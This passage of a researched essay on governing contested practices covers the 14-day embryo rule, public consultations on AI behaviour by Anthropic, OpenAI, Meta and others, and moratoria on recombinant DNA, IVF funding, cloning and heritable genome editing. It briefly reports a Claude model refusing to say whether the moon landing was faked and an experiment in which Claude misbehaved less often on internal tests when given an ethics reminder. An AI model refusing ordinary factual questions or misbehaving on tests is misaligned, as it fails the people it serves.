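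The Warnock Committee could leave open why embryos matter because its members agreed on which objects were embryos. With embryo models, people have to settle at least part of why embryos matter before they can decide which objects count as embryos. Models also won't end the dispute about real embryos. The Nuffield Council thinks they are unlikely ever to replace embryo research, since scientists need real embryos to check whether a model is accurate.

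### Is a limit that moves a moral limit?

Smajdor also doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. Scientists accepted the limit while they could not keep embryos alive that long in the lab, and asked for an extension once they could. She suggests that the rule may only have been a symbol of what the public would tolerate.

Opponents of embryo research had predicted this in 1990, when they argued that any limit would be the start of a slippery slope. In 2017 Warnock admitted that their case had become more plausible. She believed that scientists would learn a surprising amount from even two or three more days. She still wanted to keep the rule for the time being, because she thought that only a fixed obstacle could block a slippery slope and that reopening the law might put everything gained since 1990 at risk. She called her own caution timidity and said it had everything to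 do with politics.

Cavaliere adds that being able to keep embryos alive longer is not in itself a reason to do it. She also thinks supporters of extending the limit weigh the benefits to society against the harm to embryos, which they consider negligible, but wrongly leave out the citizens who feel that the state has dismissed their deepest convictions.

Defenders of revision see the limit instead as a fence, a comparison of Chan's that the Nuffield Council cites. Scientists have to stop there while society considers the evidence and decides whether to let them through. On this view, a longer limit would have brought no benefit in 1984, because nobody could have used it, so there was little to weigh against the embryo's claims. Technical progress can therefore be a good reason to review the limit, although it cannot determine the result.

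The reply is convincing only if a review can end in refusal, and the record on that is mixed. The 2017 workshop did not support a change, and Parliament tightened the law when it banned reproductive cloning. But Parliament has also allowed embryo research for more purposes, extended the maximum storage time for embryos to 55 years and, in 2015, allowed a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondrial DNA, despite a long-standing international norm against heritable genetic changes. Opponents who lost most of these decisions have some reason to call the process a slippery slope.

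It also matters whether the argument for a new limit gives a reason to stop there. Blackshaw and Rodger criticise the argument that research on an embryo too old to implant is harmless because the embryo has no potential to become a person. The same reasoning would permit experiments on a 20-week fetus if a laboratory could grow one. The HFEA's argument that scientists should get the most research value from every donated embryo also gives no clear reason to stop at a particular age. The black box argument is better in this respect because it becomes much weaker at around 28 days, when tissue from ended pregnancies becomes available.

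### What a checkable limit on AI would need

Suppose Indonesia's education ministry wants to reassure a parent who fears that a chatbot tutor will weaken her child's faith. It could require the tutor to refer any question about whether God exists to a teacher, rather than impose a general duty to respect religion. The specific rule would be closer to a day limit on embryo research, because an examiner could see whether the tutor had followed it. To test the rule, the ministry could have a devout examiner and a secular one separately mark the same 200 conversations. If they often disagreed, the ministry would need to rewrite the rule. Even if the rule were clear, pupils would lose some worthwhile discussions, and it would not catch subtler influences on their faith.

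Inspectors would need to test the version that pupils actually use, without warning and with questions the company had not seen. The company would also have to record which version ran each day, as a laboratory records when it created each embryo, so that inspectors would know about any update since their last visit.

The ministry could make permission to supply schools depend on passing, which would give companies something to lose. If the tutor used an open-weight model, the ministry could license whoever ran it for the school. The licence should cover any automated service that answers pupils' questions, because a definition based on today's technology might not cover later technology, just as the definition of an embryo nearly failed to cover cloned embryos. The licence would not cover the chatbot on a pupil's own phone.

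Before adopting the limit, the ministry should find out whether existing tutors already meet it. If they all do, the rule may still reassure parents, but years of perfect compliance would be little evidence that companies will obey once doing so means giving something up. The ministry should therefore decide from the start who will hear the first request to relax the limit and what evidence the company must provide.

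## Convening people across cultures on how AI should behave

An education ministry can decide who hears a company's request to relax the rules for its AI tutor, but nobody has that authority over the behaviour specification of a model used in nearly every country. Since 2023, AI developers and non-profit groups have used votes, surveys and meetings to ask the public how AI should behave. No legislature was waiting for the results, although some of these exercises reached far more people than the Warnock Committee heard from.

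### Anthropic's public constitution of 2023

Anthropic ran an early experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI.

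The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, and participants contributed over 1,100 and cast 38,252 votes. The team then removed duplicates, nonsense and anything offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements. It classed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. But a commission might well want to discuss whether an AI should inform on its users.

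The team turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution and trained one model on it and another, in the same way, on Anthropic's own constitution. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, though the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. The public's model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

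The public's model remained an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one of the public's principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Huang and colleagues warn that other publics would probably write a different constitution. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

### How the counting rule picks the winner

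Huang and colleagues did not simply choose the statements with the most votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people vote on how a chatbot should answer a couple who ask about discarding their frozen embryos. Under statement X, the chatbot would reassure them that discarding embryos is morally acceptable. Under statement Y, it would describe the main moral views and leave the decision to the couple.

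| Invented figures | Group A (80% of people) | Group B (20%) | Overall approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.095 |
| Statement Y | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.455 |

X wins by majority count, although only one in ten members of group B approves of it. Y wins on the multiplied score because both groups support it.

Now suppose the organisers divide the same 1,000 people into two halves by age, and the members of group B happen to be spread evenly between them. In each half, 78% approve of X and 69% approve of Y, so X scores 0.61 and Y scores 0.48. X wins although nobody has changed a vote, so whoever chooses the groups can determine the result.

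Sorting people by their votes takes some of that power away from the organisers, but it can hide small communities. A religious group that makes up 2% of Americans would have about 20 members in a sample of 1,002. If the software put them in a group of 700, their unanimous opposition would lower that group's approval by less than three percentage points. The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". That description fits communities too small to form their own group, but the score protects larger minorities.

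A worldwide vote also requires choosing whether to give equal weight to each person or to each country. India would outweigh the whole of Europe if people counted equally, but would have only as much influence as Malta if countries did.

The multiplied score also favours bland statements. If 97% of group A and 95% of group B agreed that the chatbot should be respectful, that statement would score 0.92, well above X and Y. In the real experiment, the cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each. Statement Y would have failed. One statement that missed the cut-off put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. The rule excluded both without producing a compromise, but a model still has to respond when a user raises the subject.

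### OpenAI's two consultations

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and spoke to some of the teams. Most were happy with the experience, but many had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in their findings, and some suspected it already had a plan.

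The company's next attempt had a clearer effect. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant was given 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal answer, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

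People's rankings matched that model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI compared the rankings pair by pair, the baseline is the 50% that random ordering would have produced. The model had also learned from earlier data on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Politics and sex are also among the subjects most likely to divide cultures.

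Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The adopted changes are the most direct effect any of these exercises has had on the written rules for a widely used model. But OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

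The sample was also small outside the United States, averaging fewer than 40 people per country, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points for each country even if OpenAI had chosen participants at random. Participants had to read English, which excluded much of the population in countries such as Japan and Mexico.

### Meta's dataset and the choice of answers

People can choose only from the answers they are given. Meta researchers studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). They give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If a model produces four secular replies, a religious participant has to choose one of them, and the developer doesn't learn that she wanted a religious reply.

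To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to reflect different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Opinions varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 AI models. In English, the models' replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced replies independently in sets of four, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional reply.

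When the researchers told a model to write four replies that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English. People also explained their choice for 44% of all the comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues published the data for other developers to use but did not report training a deployed model on it. Their finding implies that a company that uses its own model to draft the options for a future commission could bias the result before anyone votes. The variation within countries is also a reason not to treat each nation as a single group when combining votes.

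### Global dialogues and meetings with religious leaders

The Collective Intelligence Project runs a recurring consultation called Global Dialogues. *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of 2025, reports that it held six rounds that year with over 10,000 participants in more than 70 countries. Participants considered trade-offs and other people's views before answering. The organisers found widespread support for transparency and for ways to challenge automated decisions, but also differences between regions and cultures.

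Some of the results are hard to turn into rules. For example, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but a developer cannot tell from this what a chatbot should say to a voter. A separate exercise with about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives was more practical, producing 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias, with over 70% agreement across the political groups.

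The organisation says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the Global Dialogues to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. It also says that its evaluations influenced how developers tuned their models, but gives no example of a model that changed. In 2026 it planned to make the dialogues permanent, add panels that return to the same people over time, and publish a yearly index of public trust.

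Anthropic's recent consultations have been smaller and more personal. According to Business Report (2026), the company's in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell, and other employees wrote Claude's 29,000-word constitution and consulted outside experts. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these conversations "might inform" the constitution and Claude's training.

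One conversation, in which scholars discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience, led to an experiment. Researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests, though Anthropic does not yet know whether the reminder or just the pause was responsible. The idea was about how a model keeps to its values, which people of different faiths can discuss without agreeing on what those values should be.

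It is less clear what happens to the rest of the advice. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who attended a meeting in March, told Scientific American in *The pope is warning about AI* that he thought the company was sincere, but that the meeting had left open what anyone should do with the information it produced. Cosmos Institute's *Raising Claude Forgetting Us* raises a further problem, which is that Claude reconciles conflicting religious traditions internally, before the user sees a reply. A rabbi and a bishop could each give careful advice about embryos and never learn how the model had weighed one's advice against the other's.

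The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. Gizmodo's *Anthropic has added several more religions* lists participants including the New York Board of Rabbis, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America. These bodies represent several religions, but all are based in the United States. A Hindu leader in New York may have quite different views on AI from one in Varanasi.

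### When AI drafts the common statement

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using AI to write a statement that a divided group can accept. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select one. The members criticise the statement they prefer, and the system revises it.

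In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no preference. The AI presented the majority's position better than the human mediators did, but did not differ significantly from them in including the minority's. Groups that used it became less divided, unlike groups that talked without a mediator.

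These groups had at most five members. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that in much larger groups the system might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages, so that people could check each stage. But if 100 of the 1,000 held a minority view and the organisers spread them evenly, there would be one at every table, and their view could disappear from all 100 statements in the first round.

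The topics in the original experiment were also easier to compromise on than the status of an embryo. People who disagree about the minimum wage can settle on a figure in between, whereas Warnock admitted that embryo research has no halfway point. The participants had little to lose, too. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the result affected real policy, and note that some might misstate their opinions to influence the result.

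*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, held between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. More than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to help them produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of the participants on each side supported. This is good evidence that the method can work across a violent national conflict. But the participants already wanted peace, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with people who reject compromise.

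An AI mediator can also make a disagreement look smaller by describing it in general terms. Moats and Ganguly quote a conversation from one of the projects OpenAI funded, about how a chatbot should respond to questions on abortion. The participant said that a pregnant woman should get help from people who would not push her, because "Your choice really is your choice". The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value helping others make decisions that reflect their own values. An opponent of abortion could accept that principle for most decisions and still deny that it covers abortion. Both sides could therefore vote for the principle without agreeing on what a chatbot should tell the woman.

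Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should aim for it. Other methods leave the disagreement visible. Polis can show which groups disagree and about what, and *Habermolt* (2026) describes a method that selects several statements to represent opinions proportionally. If the method chose five statements in the invented embryo vote, group B should get one of them. Tessler and colleagues also suggest statements that record what a group agrees on and where it still differs. These would help people write a balanced reply or design versions for different communities, but they would not determine what a single default should be.

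### Mandate, opponents and dissent

The Warnock Committee's proposals became law partly because its mandate covered every laboratory in the country, and none of the AI exercises had such a mandate.

| | What participants could decide | Who took part | What readers can see of the disagreement | Effect on deployed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Principles for a test model | 1,002 US adults | Votes and statements | One principle adopted |
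| OpenAI, 2025 | Rankings of replies OpenAI selected | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rankings and written reasons | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta dataset | Preferences for research | 3,603 people in five countries | Choices and many written reasons | None reported |
| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Advice to developers and governments | Over 10,000 people in more than 70 countries | Differences by region and culture | Influence claimed, no example given |
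| Anthropic, 2026 | Advice on Claude's character | Invited scholars, clergy and ethicists | The company's summary and press interviews | Undecided |

Large samples include some people who object to the majority's values, but probably too few who object to AI itself. After its 2023 projects, OpenAI noticed that people anxious about AI might be less willing to take part, according to Moats and Ganguly. In one of those projects, which included discussions led by a chatbot, people who distrusted AI and people who trusted it differed in how satisfied they were with the process. A commission that wants opponents of AI to attend may need human moderators and in-person meetings.

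Ordinary participants also cannot accept a compromise on behalf of anyone else. If an Indonesian survey participant approves a rule for AI tutors, her neighbours have no particular reason to trust it. They might trust it if a large Muslim organisation had nominated a member who argued for their position and then accepted the rule. The religious leaders Anthropic consulted have some of that authority in their own communities, but the company chose whom to invite.

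Anyone can download OpenAI's data and find the people who ranked a reply last, often with their reasons. But those people never saw the final proposals, so unlike the seven members of the Warnock Committee who dissented, they could not explain why they thought the result was wrong. A commission could fix this at little expense by sending its draft to every participant and printing the main objections alongside the final text.

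### Who could convene a commission?

A developer is a useful convener because it can change its model within weeks. But OpenAI selected the prompts, wrote the possible replies, built the model that interpreted its rules and decided which changes to accept, so anyone who objected would have to trust the company at every stage. The Collective Intelligence Project is more independent of any one developer, but it lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and cannot make either of them act.

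The United Nations has a better claim to speak for the world. Its *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that a General Assembly resolution established a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested groups. The resolution also created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose yearly reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel could study how models' answers about religion change between languages, but it has no authority to say which answer is right.

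The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the co-chairs' figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries. The official summary covered unequal access to AI, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. Two days of speeches could not accomplish what Warnock's committee did in eighteen meetings.

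Attendance was also uneven. African representatives complained that frequent visa refusals keep their experts out of such meetings, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*. A commission on cultural disagreement would be badly damaged if rich countries' visa decisions determined who could attend. Rotating the meetings between regions would help.

Political rivalry is a larger obstacle. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China, which produce most of the leading models, moving further apart in the summer of the dialogue. Beforehand, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed six results for the dialogue's first two meetings, including a shared way to evaluate advanced models and a mechanism to help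 national rules work together. None was mainly about moral disagreement, which may have been wise, given that the UN's attempt to agree on cloning ended in a non-binding declaration that fewer than half its members supported.

A smaller group of countries could probably do more. Suppose Indonesia, Italy and Denmark jointly appointed a commission on how AI tutors should handle questions about religion, and agreed in advance to buy tutors only from companies that responded to its report. Religious and secular organisations could each nominate members. Unlike the UN dialogue, the commission would have a narrow subject and something to offer companies. It would not bind China or the United States, or control what pupils used at home, but other countries could adopt its rules if they worked.

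### When the company can ignore the result

Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic technology group POPVOX, who argues that a consultation is democratic only if it is binding. Without something at stake, she says, it is merely "market research". Her criticism fits an exercise whose results a company can quietly drop. But the Warnock Committee's report was also only advice, and MPs at first voted to support a bill that contradicted it.

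The difference is who made the final decision. MPs debated embryo research in public, voted on the record and had to face voters who disagreed. OpenAI's reviewers met privately, and a user in Kenya cannot vote them out. A company may well have good reasons to reject public advice. For instance, OpenAI worried that permissive rules might allow mass manipulation, a risk that people ranking one reply at a time could not have seen. But unless it publishes its reasoning on each proposal, outsiders cannot tell such a reason from commercial convenience.

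Companies would find it easier to accept a duty to respond to the commission's recommendations than a duty to follow them. Before the commission began, a company could sign a contract to answer every recommendation within, say, 90 days, stating whether it would adopt the recommendation, when and why. The commission could then publish a reply. Because a new sentence in a behaviour specification may have little effect on the model's answers, independent testers would ask the model the same questions before and after each change the company accepted, in every language the commission used. If the company missed the deadline, the countries that had appointed the commission could stop buying the company's AI tutors.

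## Declaring a moratorium and ending it

While a commission prepares its report, the product it is studying usually stays on sale. A government, profession or company can instead declare a moratorium, which suspends a practice until someone decides what to do about it. People who want a permanent ban and people who want more safety tests often both support a moratorium because they prefer it to letting the practice continue. Their disagreement returns when somebody proposes to end it.

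Whoever declares a moratorium has to choose what to suspend, whom to bind, how long the suspension lasts, what ends it and who checks that people comply. Four cases from genetics and embryo research differ on nearly all of these choices.

| | What stopped | Whom it bound | How long | What would end it | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | The riskiest experiments | Scientists, voluntarily | Seven months | A conference on the hazards | Other scientists |
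| US research on IVF, 1980 | Federal funding | Anyone who wanted a federal grant | 13 years | Review by a board that no longer existed | Funding officials |
| Reproductive cloning in Israel, 1999 | Cloning a person | Everyone in Israel | Four to seven years at a time | An expiry date, unless parliament renews the ban | A national committee on medical experiments |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Nobody, except through national laws | No fixed period | Evidence of safety and broad agreement | Nobody internationally |

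### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and cause cancer. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote an open letter asking for a halt until an international conference had assessed the hazards, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The journal Science published the letter on 26 July.

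Berg's group wanted to stop only the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these included work with animal tumour viruses and work that would make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed".

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed almost unanimously that every experiment needed physical containment, such as sealed cabinets, and biological containment, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most recombinant DNA work could then go ahead with precautions matched to its risk. The NIH issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

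Nobody inspected laboratories during those seven months, so the pause depended on scientists' willingness to comply. Berg and his colleagues were giving up some of their own experiments, which made it easier to ask others to do the same. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and everyone knew the conference was coming. Little money was at stake yet, although Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, midway through the pause.

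The scientists at Asilomar all wanted to prevent an epidemic, so they had to settle only how likely one was and how to make it less likely. The organisers kept the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

They also invited few outsiders. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier kinds of experiment at Harvard and MIT. The council appointed a board of local residents, who heard evidence for several months and recommended letting the work resume with safeguards slightly stricter than the federal ones. Their recommendation suggests that people with no stake in the research can also agree to end a moratorium, at least when the dispute is about safety.

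### A funding halt that nobody declared

From 1975, US rules required an ethics board to review any application for federal money to study IVF. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare (HEW), created the board in 1978. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) describes thirteen doctors, scientists and ethicists assigned to hold hearings around the country. According to the preface to the board's own report, the department could not support any IVF research until the board had given its advice.

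The Ethics Advisory Board reported in 1979, five years before the Warnock Committee, and found embryo research acceptable up to 14 days after fertilisation. A later National Academies report quotes the Board's view that the embryo deserves "profound respect", though not necessarily the full legal and moral rights of a person. The members explained that "acceptable" meant ethically defensible, not that opponents of the research were unreasonable.

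The government let the board lapse in 1980, before it had approved any applications, according to the Guttmacher Institute. The rule requiring the board's review remained in force, so officials could not fund any project. Nobody had voted to suspend the research, and the only official inquiry had supported it.

The halt lasted through the presidencies of Ronald Reagan and George Bush. Hoke notes in *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research* that both administrations opposed abortion and had the support of groups who believed that human life begins at fertilisation. They could keep the halt in place just by leaving the board's seats empty, without having to persuade Congress to ban embryo research.

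The halt covered only federal money, so private clinics went on treating patients and studying IVF. Taxpayers who objected to embryo research no longer had to help pay for it, but the halt did not protect embryos in private laboratories. Work there also went ahead without the ethical review that comes with a federal grant.

Congress abolished the requirement in 1993 through the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act*. The act also barred officials from withholding money from an approved project on ethical grounds unless they first convened a board to study the question. Applications began to reach the NIH that summer, according to BioWorld, but the agency was reluctant to fund them without guidelines, so it set up the panel that reported in 1994.

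Hoke reports in *President's Action On Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists* that when President Clinton rejected part of that panel's advice, many researchers thought he was trying to appease the new conservative majority in Congress. Congress then passed a funding ban that was no better for scientists than the halt of the 1980s, but elected politicians had voted for this one and could vote to end it.

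### Israel's ban with an expiry date

After scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997, an American presidential commission recommended a ban on cloning people that would expire after three to five years. Congress never passed one, but Israel's parliament, the Knesset, unanimously approved a five-year ban in December 1998. BioWorld reported that the ban's sponsor, Hagai Merom, wanted time to assess the moral and scientific questions.

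The Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999) forbids human cloning and the use of permanently altered eggs or sperm to create a person. Under the law as amended, violations carry up to four years in prison. The health minister may permit particular kinds of genetic alteration if a national committee recommends it and it does not harm human dignity, but may not permit cloning. The committee must report on developments every year.

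Politicians have argued repeatedly about whether to make the ban permanent. In 2004 the Knesset's science committee wanted a permanent ban, but ministers objected, according to Hayadan's *Ban on cloning for five years*. At the next renewal, scientists persuaded the committee that a permanent law would discourage even non-reproductive cloning research, because researchers would fear having to abandon it later. The result was a seven-year extension, as The Jerusalem Post's *Anti cloning law renewed for 7 years* reports.

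That article also describes the main weakness of an expiry date, which is that a ban can lapse if the government is late to renew it. The Israeli government had presented its bill late, as it had five years earlier, so for a time anyone who tried to clone a person in Israel would have escaped punishment. Russia passed a five-year ban in 2002 and let it expire in 2007. The Knesset Research and Information Center's *מעמדן של הוראות חוק האוסרות שיבוט* (2009) found that Russia had not replaced it by 2009, whereas California had made its own five-year ban permanent. Neglect therefore ended Russia's ban but prolonged the American halt on IVF funding, which continued until someone acted to end it.

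The renewals have helped Israel keep its definitions up to date. In 2016 the Knesset extended the ban to any method of cloning, by 31 votes to 2, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset passes law against human cloning for next 4 years*. In 2024 the government proposed to cover people made from altered cells other than eggs and sperm, in case science makes that possible. Its bill, *הצעת חוק איסור התערבות גנטית (שיבוט אדם ושינוי גנטי בתאי רבייה)* (2024), explains that the ban should stay temporary because an unfamiliar but worthwhile technique could appear within four or five years.

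Supervision has been less reliable. The minutes of the Knesset Science and Technology Committee's July 2024 meeting (*פרוטוקול מס' 38 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה*, 2024) show that the Knesset never debated the report for 2021 because it had no science committee at the time. The national committee had not yet approved any research under the exception for genetic alteration.

At that meeting the acting chairman, Yasser Hujirat, asked why the Weizmann Institute had grown its embryo model without the national committee's approval. Officials answered that the work had complied with the law, but they had not settled whether it needed approval. The committee's legal adviser thought the latest amendment would forbid such work. That reading may be wrong, because the government's bill covered altered cells only when someone used them to create a person.

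### Heritable genome editing before and after He Jiankui

In December 2015, scientists and ethicists from several countries held a summit in Washington on editing human genes. The organisers supported laboratory research but wrote that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness, and until there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. The organisers did not say whose consensus they meant, or who would decide whether it existed.

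At the next summit, in November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. He Jiankui spent three years in prison, and *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has returned to gene editing research without government support.

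The 2015 statement could not stop He Jiankui because it had no legal force. Chinese guidelines forbade using research embryos for reproduction but set no criminal penalty, so the court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Several American scientists had known about He's plans but had no obvious body to report them to.

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in Nature for a moratorium with clearer terms. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that they wanted countries to agree not to allow pregnancies from germline-edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then approve a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years and found broad consensus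 among its own people. Other countries could keep their bans. The plan required national consensus instead of worldwide consensus, which nobody could expect. Critics thought a moratorium would be hard to enforce or lift, and preferred strict regulation.

No such agreement followed. In July 2021 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended more practical measures, including a registry of trials and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe work. These would help scientists who learned of a plan like He's, though a registry contains only what researchers choose to enter.

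National rules have probably done more. In 2020 Françoise Baylis, who co-wrote the call in Nature, and her colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly allowed it. Some of these policies are only guidelines, so the count overstates how many countries could punish someone for it. The United States has no statute against the practice, but since 2015 Congress has used spending bills to stop the drug regulator from considering trials.

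A moratorium made up of national rules can weaken in one country without anyone intending it. In May 2024 South Africa issued research guidelines with a new section on heritable editing, and few people noticed until an article in October argued that the guidelines allowed such editing. Medical Brief reports that the chair of the council responsible called that reading "unconvincing" and said that the National Health Act still prohibited it. China, by contrast, tightened its rules in July 2024 by banning clinical research on heritable editing, according to CMS's *China publishes ethical guidelines and bans human genome editing research*.

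Nobody has publicly reported another edited child since 2019. The rules may be part of the reason, but the technique is also still unreliable. In June 2026 the ISCT, an international society for cell and gene therapy, pointed to a report that a newer method of editing embryos had fixed some mutations and created others.

### The ten-year call and the companies

On 27 May 2025 the ISCT and two other organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, as the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine announced in *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force and is meant to guide legislatures.

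The organisations repeated it that November in response to news of companies planning to edit embryos. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) lists what would have to change: there would need to be strong international governance, a compelling medical reason, and evidence of safety over several generations, starting with monkeys or other primates. Macaques usually have their first young at about four or five, so an edited monkey born today might have grandchildren in about ten years. Ten years is therefore close to the minimum time needed to gather this evidence.

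The claim that there is little medical need for editing rests mainly on embryo testing. If both parents carry a faulty gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 25% chance of inheriting the disease. A couple with four embryos would have only a 0.4% chance (0.25⁴) that all four were affected, so they could usually choose a healthy one. Editing would offer most to the few couples whose embryos would all inherit a disease. But testing means discarding the affected embryos. A couple who regard embryos as persons may not accept that alternative, so the medical need for editing depends partly on people's values.

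Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give separate reasons to wait at least ten years: the lack of medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Companies that sell gene therapies have a commercial reason to agree. The three organisations fear that a scandal over edited babies would damage trust in the whole field.

Investors have continued to fund embryo gene editing. 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two other American companies closed within about a year without having announced a scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and the founders of Manhattan Genomics fell out over where to operate.

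Cathy Tie, one of Manhattan's founders, started another company, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. According to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026), Origin wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, it will answer the safety objection but not the ethical one.

### What evidence can end and what it cannot

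A simple model shows why. Suppose a person will support lifting the moratorium only if

b − p × h − m > 0

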